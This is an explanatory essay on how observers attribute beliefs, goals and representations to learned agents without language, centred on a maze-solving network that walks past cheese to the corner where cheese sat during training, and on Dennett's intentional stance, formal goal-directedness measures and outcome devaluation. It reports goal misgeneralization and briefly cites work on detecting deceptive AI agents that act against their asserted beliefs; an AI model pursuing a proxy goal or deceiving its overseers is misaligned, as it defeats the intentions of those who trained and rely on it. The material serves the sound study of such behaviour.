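# Attributing beliefs, goals and representational content to learned agents without language

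## Agents without language and what is attributed to them

People explain one another's actions by their beliefs and desires, and they learn much about these from conversation. Someone searching a coat can say that she wants her keys and thinks she left them in the pocket. Animals cannot say such things, and neither can many artificial agents, such as a neural network that is trained to play a video game and outputs only moves. Philosophers of mind and researchers in animal behaviour have long asked whether such agents have beliefs and goals, and how an observer could identify them. Machine learning has made the question practical, because engineers want to know what goals a trained system pursues before they use it in situations where it hasn't been tested.

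A network that solves mazes makes a good test case because researchers know how it learned and can inspect every number inside it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a series of networks to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top-right corner square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 block for the second, and so on up to 15 by 15. Researchers have studied the fifth network, trained with the 5 by 5 region, most closely. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tested it with the cheese outside that region. The mouse often passed the turning that led to the cheese and went to the top-right corner. In other mazes it reached the cheese, and in some it reached neither.

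The network walked past the cheese to the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been during training. Four explanations fit this behavior. The network may have wanted the cheese and believed it was in the corner. It may have wanted to reach the corner and been indifferent to the cheese. It may have wanted both, but the corner more. Or it may have had no wants or beliefs, only a tendency, left by training, to go up and to the right.

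Observers rarely find it difficult to attribute goals and knowledge to agents without language. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched artificial agents learn to cross a grid with hazards and described what they saw. Of the 264 statements collected, 23 concerned the agent's goals ("It is trying to avoid the ice") and 36 concerned its knowledge. One observer explained that the agent knew which tiles to avoid "because he memorized it", although the agents had produced only movements. The fact that people readily describe an agent in mental terms is therefore poor evidence that those terms apply to it.

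### How the network learned

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to probabilities of actions. In the maze, the rule is a network with about 3.5 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The agent observes a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze and can step in any of four directions or do nothing. It has no memory between steps, so each move depends only on the current image.

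A reward function assigns numbers to situations or actions. Reaching the cheese yielded a reward of 10 and ended the run. Reinforcement learning looks for a policy whose rewards add up to as much as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return from time *t* as

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, which favours the shorter route.

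The learning algorithm let the network act, recorded the results, and adjusted the parameters so that actions with better returns than expected became more probable. It repeated this over 200 million time steps in 100,000 mazes. No one gave the network an instruction, a description of the task or the word "cheese". The algorithm used the reward only to adjust the parameters, and the network never received it as an input.

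A reward's numerical value does not specify a goal by itself. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" has meaning only through the preferences over behaviour that it helps to express. Multiplying every reward in the maze by ten, for example, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

The rewards in this case were also consistent with more than one goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares a true goal (reach the cheese) with a proxy goal (reach the corner). It calls a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a maze gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. When the cheese is always in the corner square, every training maze is non-distinguishing. In the 5 by 5 version, the cheese may be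 a few squares from the corner, so the network has to respond to it at the end of the route, but this was not enough to make the network go to the cheese everywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that a wider region helped, but that networks kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

What the maze network could have got wrong depends partly on how much it observes. An agent has full observability when its observation reveals everything about the present state that matters for what happens next, and partial observability when some of this is hidden. The maze network has full observability because its picture shows the whole maze. A rat in a real maze sees only a stretch of corridor, and two corridors may look the same. For partially observable cases, engineers define a "belief state", b_t = p(w_t | h_t), which is the probability of each state of the world w, given the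 history h of observations and actions. Despite its name, this is a mathematical object, and it usually takes far too much computation to calculate exactly. Defining it leaves open whether a given network or rat has anything like it.

A rat that heads for the wrong corner may not know where the cheese is. That explanation is harder to apply to the network, because its input shows the cheese at every step. Anyone who attributes a false belief about the cheese to the network has to suppose that it doesn't detect the cheese in the image, or that something retained from training overrides that input.

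### Attitude, content and vehicle

The four explanations of the walk to the corner differ in more than one way, and philosophers have terms for these differences. An attitude is a kind of state, such as believing or wanting, and its content is what the state represents. An agent can believe or want the same content, such as that the mouse is at the cheese. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains the difference between believing and wanting by direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit the state, and the desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the agent wants.

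A vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries a content. In a brain, it might be the firing of a population of neurons. In the maze network, it would be a pattern of activations, the values the network's units take while processing an image. The term is useful partly because, as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*, one can pick out a vehicle without deciding which content it carries, or whether it carries any.

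Martínez also distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs. Some representations may do both. Mini and colleagues found activations that track the cheese's position. Such a pattern could mean "the cheese is here", "go here", or both, and we cannot tell which just from knowing the square it corresponds to.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

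Most theories of representation require that a state can misrepresent, meaning that it can occur when its content does not hold. Martínez describes a toy theory, which nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it and so can never misrepresent. Suppose a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb both cause the same state in a viewer. On the toy theory, that state means "red wall, or white wall lit red", and it is accurate both times. Calling the state a representation then adds nothing to a list of its causes, which is why most theories require that misrepresentation be possible.

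Researchers who study the internals of neural networks face the same puzzle. *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part I*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, imagines an activation that responds to horses and occasionally to a cow at night. Judged by correlation alone, it detects horses-or-cows-at-night without error. The dialogue proposes asking what training optimised the activation to respond to, which gives a standard by which a response can be wrong. One commenter preferred to count the response as a mistake only if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would reveal.

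Whether the maze network can have a false belief depends on the choice of standard. A pattern inside the network might peak at the corner while the cheese lies at the bottom of the maze. If the pattern means "cheese here", it is wrong, and the error helps explain the network's walk. If it means "cheese here, or corner here", it is accurate, so the walk can no longer be explained by a false belief.

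Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, include the possibility of error in a working test for representation. A state represents a property in a task if it bears information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform the task, and if the state can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the last condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so need not be part of a diagnostic test. This disagreement is about what a researcher has to check, and it does not support the toy theory, on which error would be impossible.

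An attributed goal must be one the network could fail to achieve, just as an attributed belief must be one that could be false. If an observer says the network wants to be wherever it ends up, every path satisfies that goal, so the attribution doesn't help predict which path the network will take.

### What an interpreter loses without language

An interpreter of people can start from avowals, statements in which someone reports their own mental state ("I thought the shop was open"). Avowals may be insincere or mistaken, but each bears on one belief or desire, whereas an action usually reflects several. People can also act in ways that contradict their avowals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) counts an agent's acting against its own asserted beliefs as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. The maze network produces no assertions, so its actions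 cannot provide this kind of evidence.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition*, the psychologists Premack and Woodruff tried in 1978 to develop signals that chimpanzees could use in place of the verbal reports children give. The chimpanzees had to be trained to use the signals before the experiments, so they might have learned only an association and not been reporting anything. The same objection would apply if an engineer gave the maze network an extra output for "cheese here" and rewarded it for correct use.

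Language also lets a speaker say which of several descriptions of one thing she has in mind. In the training mazes, the mouse started at the bottom left, so "the top-right region", "where the cheese always is" and "the far end from the start" all described the same place. Bermúdez (2003), in *Ascribing Thoughts to Nonlinguistic Creatures*, observes that a creature may grasp a single state of affairs in many ways, so identifying which objects its thoughts are about is only the first step in determining their content.

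Experiments can draw some of these distinctions. Langosco and colleagues trained another network to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the network went to the gem 89% of the time, so "yellow thing" describes its target better than "diagonal line". The method works only where an experimenter can build a test in which the descriptions predict different behavior. For the network trained to reach cheese, no arrangement of walls and cheese can distinguish "the top-right region" from "the region where the cheese was during training", because they are the same region.

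A person can say whether she would still go to the corner if the cheese were gone, and can answer similar questions about many other situations that nobody has staged. If an agent has no language, someone has to stage those situations to find out what it would do. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought the inability to ask questions was a very serious loss. He is usually read as holding that creatures without language do not think, but Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that he meant only that nobody will ever be able to confirm that they do.

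### The evidence that remains

An observer can still study the agent's choices, what it would do if things were different, the regularities in its environment, its learning history and its internal states.

An agent's choices help to decide between rival explanations only where those explanations predict different choices. Each maze has exactly one shortest route between any two squares, so the routes to the cheese and to the corner typically coincide up to a fork, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. Steps before the fork favour neither explanation. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which trains a model to infer desires, beliefs and goals from an agent's path, reports the same ambiguity in early stretches of the path. The method also assumes that agents take close to the shortest route to their goal, and the inferred beliefs could be checked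 only because the simulator stored the true ones. With a familiar animal, the observer can often take one part of the explanation for granted. Dogs want food, so a dog's approach to an unattended plate is good evidence that it believes there is food on the plate, but with the maze network both the desire and the belief are in doubt.

Moving the cheese is a simple counterfactual test because it breaks the link between cheese and corner that held throughout training. An observer who did not know about that link would find the network's walk to the corner baffling, so explaining the behaviour requires knowledge of the environment and the learning history. The network's history is fully recorded, including the reward, while a wild animal's is mostly guesswork. Even a complete history shows only which behaviour earned reward, and several features of the maze coincided with the reward.

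Artificial agents differ most from animals in how accessible their internal states are, since researchers can record and alter any activation. The two main tools are probes, which read activations, and interventions, which change them. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's activations, such as the location of the cheese from activations recorded in thousands of mazes. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises this worry about Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, because a probe can recover the state of the board from its activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) found the problem in practice. Its probes detected information about the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location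 tested in a language network, whereas interventions singled out far fewer locations.

An activation intervention changes a network's activations while it runs, to test whether its behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. One common version records activations while the network processes one maze and pastes them into its run on another. If the pasted activations encode the cheese's position and the network uses them, the mouse should move as though the cheese were where it was in the first maze. In Othello-GPT, changing the activations that encoded the board changed the moves, which is evidence that the network was using those activations.

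Internal evidence can also change which choices count as sensible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to judge agents' behaviour against the beliefs they appear to hold as well as against the facts. For example, a route that looks like an aimless detour on the true map may be the shortest one on the agent's internal map.

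## Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals

An observer who thinks the maze network wants to reach the corner can use that to predict its moves in a new maze. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief and desire on this kind of prediction. An observer takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system by treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what serves its desires, given its beliefs. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that a system has beliefs if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably across many situations, and that having beliefs requires nothing more.

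### Three ways to predict a system

Dennett compared the intentional stance with two other strategies for predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance finds out what the system is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this informally when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that the system will work as designed. Most people can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and one then has to use the physical stance.

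The intentional stance has four steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would. Dennett's working rule for beliefs is to attribute every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. For people, the list of desires starts with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

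Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict the computer's next move by tracing currents through its chips or working through its program line by line. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position. If taking a knight would lose it a rook, it will probably not take the knight. This reasoning rarely identifies a single move, but Dennett estimated that it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen likely ones.

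The strategy also works on a thermostat, which turns the boiler off when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. An engineer who understands the mechanism gains nothing from this description. Dennett nevertheless counted the thermostat as a minimal case of a believer, and held that it differs from a person only in degree, though the difference is very large.

Dennett's rules give a poor first prediction of the maze network's behaviour. They imply that the network knows where the cheese is and wants it, so they fail in the many mazes where the mouse walked past the turning to the cheese. Attributing a desire for the corner predicts the mouse's path better in those mazes but worse in the ones where it reached the cheese. The intentional stance allows such revisions, but an observer who can revise both beliefs and desires can make them fit a wide range of behaviour.

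### Useful fictions and real patterns

If a correct prediction were enough to justify attributing beliefs, everything would have beliefs. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replied that attributing them to the lectern gives us no predictive power that we lacked before, because we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to match.

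This reply seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict every human movement from the positions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. Dennett answered that such Martians would miss patterns in our behavior. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict each finger movement on the telephone. But countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and only a description that mentions what the broker wants and believes captures what these movements share. Dennett said that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

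*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) later gave a test for whether a pattern is real. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, "ten rows of ninety: ten black, ten white, and so on" is much shorter, even with a list of the dots that break the rule. As the number of exceptions grows, the description gets longer, and a picture of pure noise has no description shorter than the full list.

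The test helps to separate real patterns from useful fictions, which are descriptions that people use for convenience although they are strictly false. An electrician told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. A rule about electrical resistance would describe the lightning's path equally well without mentioning wants. Philosophers disagree about whether some familiar cases are real patterns or useful fictions. When Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, one critic thought these were obviously fictions and another thought they were obviously real. Dennett thought that a centre of gravity deserves to be taken seriously because it helps to describe real forces. He contrasted it with the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is equally well defined but useless.

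The same data can contain more than one imperfect pattern. "Goes to the corner, with these exceptions" and "goes to the cheese, with those exceptions" might both shorten a record of the maze network's runs. Dennett held that when two interpretations predict about equally well, no further fact settles which beliefs and desires the system has. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this view is, and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can translate its physical states into the states of the pattern. An interpretation that needs a long list of special cases would do poorly by this criterion.

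*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, adds the condition that attributing beliefs and goals must group behaviours that a mechanical account would leave separate. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single physiological mechanism covers just those cases. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get food" does cover them. The thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism already accounts for everything it does.

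For Dennett, what makes a system a believer is that we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as one. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues instead that if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, this is evidence that it is an agent, but not what makes it one. The success of explanations that mention gravity is likewise evidence that gravity exists. List uses this argument against the objection that talk of an AI system's goals is only a handy way to describe a mechanism. People have goals even though they are also made of mechanisms, so a complete low-level description of a system need not make the high-level one false.

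Dennett's and List's views differ when someone predicts a system's behaviour very well from a supposed goal, then discovers that the system works from a stored list of responses. On Dennett's official criterion, the discovery changes nothing unless it affects the predictions. On List's view, it could outweigh the earlier evidence. List's argument also depends on the word "only". Treating the maze network as an agent is convenient, but this strongly supports its agency only if a comparison shows that explanations without goals do worse.

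### Teleo-environments

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) puts part of Dennett's informal account of the intentional stance into mathematics. It represents a system only by its observable behaviour, as a transducer. A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for each pair of output and input. If an animal turns left and then smells cheese, the new transducer describes how it will behave from then on. The theorist knows the whole transducer, and so knows how the system would behave after any sequence of inputs. No real experimenter has that much information, so further behavioural tests will not settle a question that the whole transducer leaves open.

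The environment is another transducer, which receives the system's actions and returns sensory inputs. At each step it also produces a signal for success or lack of success, which the system never observes. McGregor and colleagues call an environment with such a signal a teleo-environment. The attributed goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. If no other policy achieves a higher probability than the system's in a given teleo-environment, the theorist may treat the system as an agent with the beliefs and goal that the teleo-environment describes.

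The attributed environment represents the world as the agent supposedly takes it to be, so it need not resemble the real one. This makes it easy to replace an explanation based on beliefs with one based on goals. For example, a policy that always takes the shortest route to the top-right corner is optimal in two different teleo-environments. In one, the cheese is always in that corner and success means reaching the cheese, so the attribution gives the agent a false belief about where the cheese is. In the other, the cheese may be anywhere and success means reaching the corner, which gives the agent an unexpected goal.

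An agent's beliefs should also change sensibly as it receives information. The standard rule is Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what the agent observed. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment now, the policy it turns into after the next step is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. This update, which they call value-laden filtering, takes account of the latest action and input but also, oddly, assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has.

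The reason is that the goal is to succeed "at least once", so a second success adds nothing. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, the agent's first step leads to one of two places, X or Y, which look the same to it. With probability 0.9 it succeeds at once and lands in X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it lands in Y without having succeeded, and only action B can bring success. If the right action always works, choosing A gives a total probability of success of 0.9, while choosing B gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The optimal agent therefore always chooses B, as if it were certain of being in Y, even though by ordinary updating it is probably in X.

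A theorist can describe this agent as wrongly certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues show that the theorist can also redefine the goal so that the agent can succeed at most once. Under this description, the agent updates its beliefs in the ordinary way, believes it is probably in X, and chooses B because it can gain nothing more in X. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour but attribute different beliefs to the agent.

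### Why everything has an interpretation

Every system has at least one interpretation in this framework. In a teleo-environment where success never occurs whatever the system does, all policies do equally well, so every policy is optimal, including that of a stone. Interpreting a system as optimal in such an environment is trivial because any behaviour fits the interpretation.

One could try to exclude such cases by requiring that the system's policy be the only optimal one, so that the attribution specifies exactly what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random.

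A random policy cannot be the only optimal one because it is a mixture of deterministic policies. Suppose it follows policy π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise. Its probability of success is then

V = qV₁ + (1 − q)V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the success probabilities of the two policies. A weighted average can equal the maximum only if both of its parts do, so π₁ and π₂ are optimal as well. In the other direction, one can build a suitable teleo-environment for any deterministic policy. As long as the system does exactly what that policy prescribes, each step brings an even chance of success, and the first departure makes success impossible from then on. This amounts to saying that the system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. The lectern's devotion to its place has the same form.

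The result changes if one compares a policy only with others that have similar limits. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a version of the absent-minded driver, a standard problem in decision theory. In a simple form, a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always exits leaves too early, and one who never exits misses both. A driver who exits with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one quarter when p is one half. Exiting at random half the time is therefore the only optimal policy among drivers without memory.

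McGregor and colleagues conclude that optimal behaviour has no special feature that distinguishes agents from everything else. They also accept that their framework shows which attributions are consistent with a system's behaviour but cannot rank them, which is central to Dennett's view. They doubt that the attribution "it believes it must do exactly this" would ever help to explain a real agent.

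### Checking the internal states

A transducer leaves out how a system works inside. Requiring the attributed beliefs to match the system's internal states might remove the triviality. Biehl and Virgo (2022) define a test with this requirement in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem that specifies the hidden states, how they change and produce observations, and the reward for each action in each state.

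The test uses a map, ψ, that assigns to each internal state m of the system a probability distribution over the hidden states. The map must meet two conditions. First, when an observation moves the system from m to m′, ψ(m′) must be the distribution that Bayesian updating would produce from ψ(m). Second, in each state m, the system's output ω(m) must be the optimal action for an agent with beliefs ψ(m), so ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m)), where π\* is the optimal policy.

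Biehl and Virgo give an example based on a known decision problem with two hidden states. The system's internal state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the map, this number stands for the probability that the world is in the first state. The system takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise. It passes the test because each observation changes the number exactly as Bayesian updating requires.

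The test checks whether the attributed beliefs are consistent with each other, not whether they are true, so a system can pass even if its actions fail badly in its real environment. A system that acts sensibly can still fail, because the definition requires exact belief updating. The maze network keeps no memory between steps, so it could pass only on problems where the latest image makes all earlier ones irrelevant.

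But examining a system's internal states doesn't remove the triviality. For any system whose next state follows from its present state and input, one can posit a hidden world with one state for each internal state of the system. This world changes in step with the system and rewards it for doing what it would do anyway. If the map treats each internal state as certainty that the world is in the matching state, both conditions hold by construction. Consistency is therefore too weak a requirement for either behaviour or internal states, so the methods in the next two parts test instead whether an attribution improves prediction.

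### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already set up a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs. An agent hypothesis describes it by a goal that it pursues more or less efficiently. Each hypothesis gives a probability to the actions that the observer saw. Averaging over all the device hypotheses gives M_d, and averaging over all the agent hypotheses gives M_g. If the observer starts out thinking the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

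P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and what was in front of it. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal, and chose a best move with some fixed probability and another move otherwise. The table shows how well each kind of explanation predicted six paths, measured as negative natural log probabilities (in nats), so lower is better.

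| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct walk to the magenta balloon, the difference of about 7 nats makes an agent roughly 900 times as probable as a device. The inefficient route to the blue balloon is also classified as an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that few reactive rules would get there. For the fifth path, an agent is the more probable explanation only if agents may change goals. With a single fixed goal, the agent figure rises to 92.1 and a device becomes more probable.

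This method gives little weight to made-up goals. The goal "do exactly what this system does" takes as long to describe as the behaviour itself, so an observer who gives less weight to longer descriptions will give it very little. By contrast, "it wants to win at go" is a short description of AlphaGo's policy network, whose mechanical description is mostly a huge list of numbers. Dennett's thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

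The classification depends on which hypotheses the observer includes, as Orseau and colleagues acknowledge in calling their definition relative. In their grid, a triangle whose goal was an empty corner could easily have been classified as a device, because all four available goals were balloons. A related weakness is that the formula compares the two explanations only with each other. It gives a 92% probability that the triangle on the random path is a device, even though both explanations did worse than guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps, which would give a log loss of 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats.

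### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They represent the goal as a utility function U, which gives a number to each outcome.

A goal predicts nothing until one adds how competently the system pursues it. For each level of expected utility that some policy could reach, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that reaches it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. The result is a family of model policies that runs from very poor to perfect, and the measure uses whichever predicts the system best:

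MEG_U(π) = max over π_me of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_me(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's policy, and π_me is a model policy from the family. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at decision D, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm scores the model's prediction of the system's choice, and the second scores a uniform guess. E_π is the average over what the system does.

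A single choice between two actions shows how this works. Let the better action have utility 1 and the worse one 0. The model policies choose the better action with probability e^β / (e^β + 1), where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the better action becomes certain. Suppose the system takes the better action nine times in ten. The best-fitting model does the same, which requires β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Its average score is

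0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33

A uniform guess scores ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The model scores about 0.37 nats higher, and this difference is the system's MEG. A system that always takes the better action is perfectly predictable, so the model scores 0 and the MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A system that chooses at random has a MEG of 0.

Multiplying the utilities by ten or adding a constant leaves the score unchanged, because β adjusts to compensate. The score is also 0 for any outcome that the system cannot affect. A system that always takes the worse action also scores 0.69, since β can be negative. Suppose the maze network took the corner branch nine times in ten at forks where one branch leads to the cheese and the other to the corner. It would score 0.37 at each fork for wanting the corner, and the same for wanting to avoid the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues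 mention that one could give a negative sign to systems that do worse than chance. A cheese-seeking hypothesis would then score −0.37, but avoiding the cheese and seeking the corner would still explain these choices equally well. Only forks where both branches lead away from the cheese could distinguish these two goals.

When nobody knows the system's goal, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. This brings back the triviality problem if utility may depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy then gets the maximum score for the goal of acting as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as positions in a maze. They note that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little.

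They tested the measure in a small grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent towards it. The scores fell towards 0 as they made the policy more random. They then enlarged the target from one square to four, using an optimal policy for each version. The score for the official reward fell, because reaching a bigger target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. A search over other goals still found high scores. It found a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for, confined to the nearest target squares, which predicted the agent's path better because the agent always went to those squares.

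A system may also score high for something that is only a means to its goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. The score describes behaviour only in the situations tested, so if the cheese is always in the corner, the system scores the same for reaching the cheese as for reaching the corner.

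### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such method measures an objective property of a system. In their view, a score measures only how well someone's chosen formal model fits the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the behavioural definition is too permissive, partly because of two odd cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse that wants cheese has no best route, so searching looks the same as random wandering. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, every choice serves the goal of reaching the black hole equally well. However, the MEG score is 0 in both cases, because no choice affects the outcome and the only model policy is random guessing. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal. That seems right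 for the mouse without cheese, which may want cheese very much even though its behaviour can't show it.

Their objection about the description of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or something to eat later. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour seen so far will usually fit both versions. Experiments like the one with the yellow gem can distinguish some of these goals, but only those the experimenter has already thought of.

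Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the causal diagrams behind MEG include only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This limits where researchers can use MEG, though it doesn't affect the case of a single mouse in a maze.

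Rajcic and Søgaard give two reasons to doubt that looking for goals inside the system would avoid these problems. First, different systems, or different parts of one system, may pursue the same goal by quite different internal means. Second, a goal may depend partly on the world outside, as with a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

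That experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Rajcic and Søgaard draw from it. A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the information about which task it learned, and anyone could recover that information by running the network on examples of both tasks. The classifiers failed to extract it from the raw numbers, perhaps because many different arrangements of weights produce the same behavior. The failure is a good reason not to expect one detector to work across separately trained networks, but it has little bearing on probes and activation interventions inside a single network.

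Rajcic and Søgaard are right that every score depends on choices about which outcomes, goals and situations to consider. But once a researcher has stated those choices, the score isn't a matter of opinion, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. Dennett made the same point when he said that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that its success is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may have practical value if researchers state their assumptions clearly.

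For the maze network, one such claim might be that attributing a desire for the corner predicts its turns better than attributing a desire for the cheese, across a given set of mazes with the cheese outside the training region. This claim can be false, and if it is true, it helps an engineer predict what the network will do in similar mazes. But it would be equally true of any other system that made the same moves, whatever went on inside it.

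## Goals as distinct from habits, reflexes and training rewards

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that pressing brings, or because it has pressed hundreds of times in the same cage and the situation now triggers the movement. The presses look the same, but psychologists count only the first kind as the pursuit of a goal, and they have designed experiments to tell the two apart.

### What a goal does

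A goal is an outcome that organises an agent's behaviour, so that the behaviour adapts when the means to the outcome or its value changes. An animal whose goal is food tries another route if the usual one is blocked, and stops once it is full. Abel and Ho suggest that flexibly combining goals with knowledge of the world may be the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They also hold that goals control behaviour, whereas someone can desire a cigarette and never act on that desire.

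A reflex is a response that a stimulus triggers directly. The leaves of a mimosa fold when touched, whether or not folding helps the plant at the time. A habit is learned, but like a reflex, it depends on the situation rather than on the current value of the outcome.

A function is what a trait or device is for, and a system can have a function without having a goal. Sunflowers turn towards the sun because turning helped earlier sunflowers reproduce. The maze network's designers may have built it to reach cheese, and that remains its design function even when the mouse walks past the cheese.

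An agent's goal is also distinct from its training reward. The reward shaped the network's parameters, but an agent can learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproductive success, although most people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

### Outcome devaluation

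The standard test for a goal is to change the value of the outcome and check whether the action changes too. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by the psychologist Adams. Rats first learned to press a lever for a reward. Adams then paired the reward with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats developed an aversion to the reward. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing. In the usual design, a control group receives the same food and drug on separate days and so develops no aversion.

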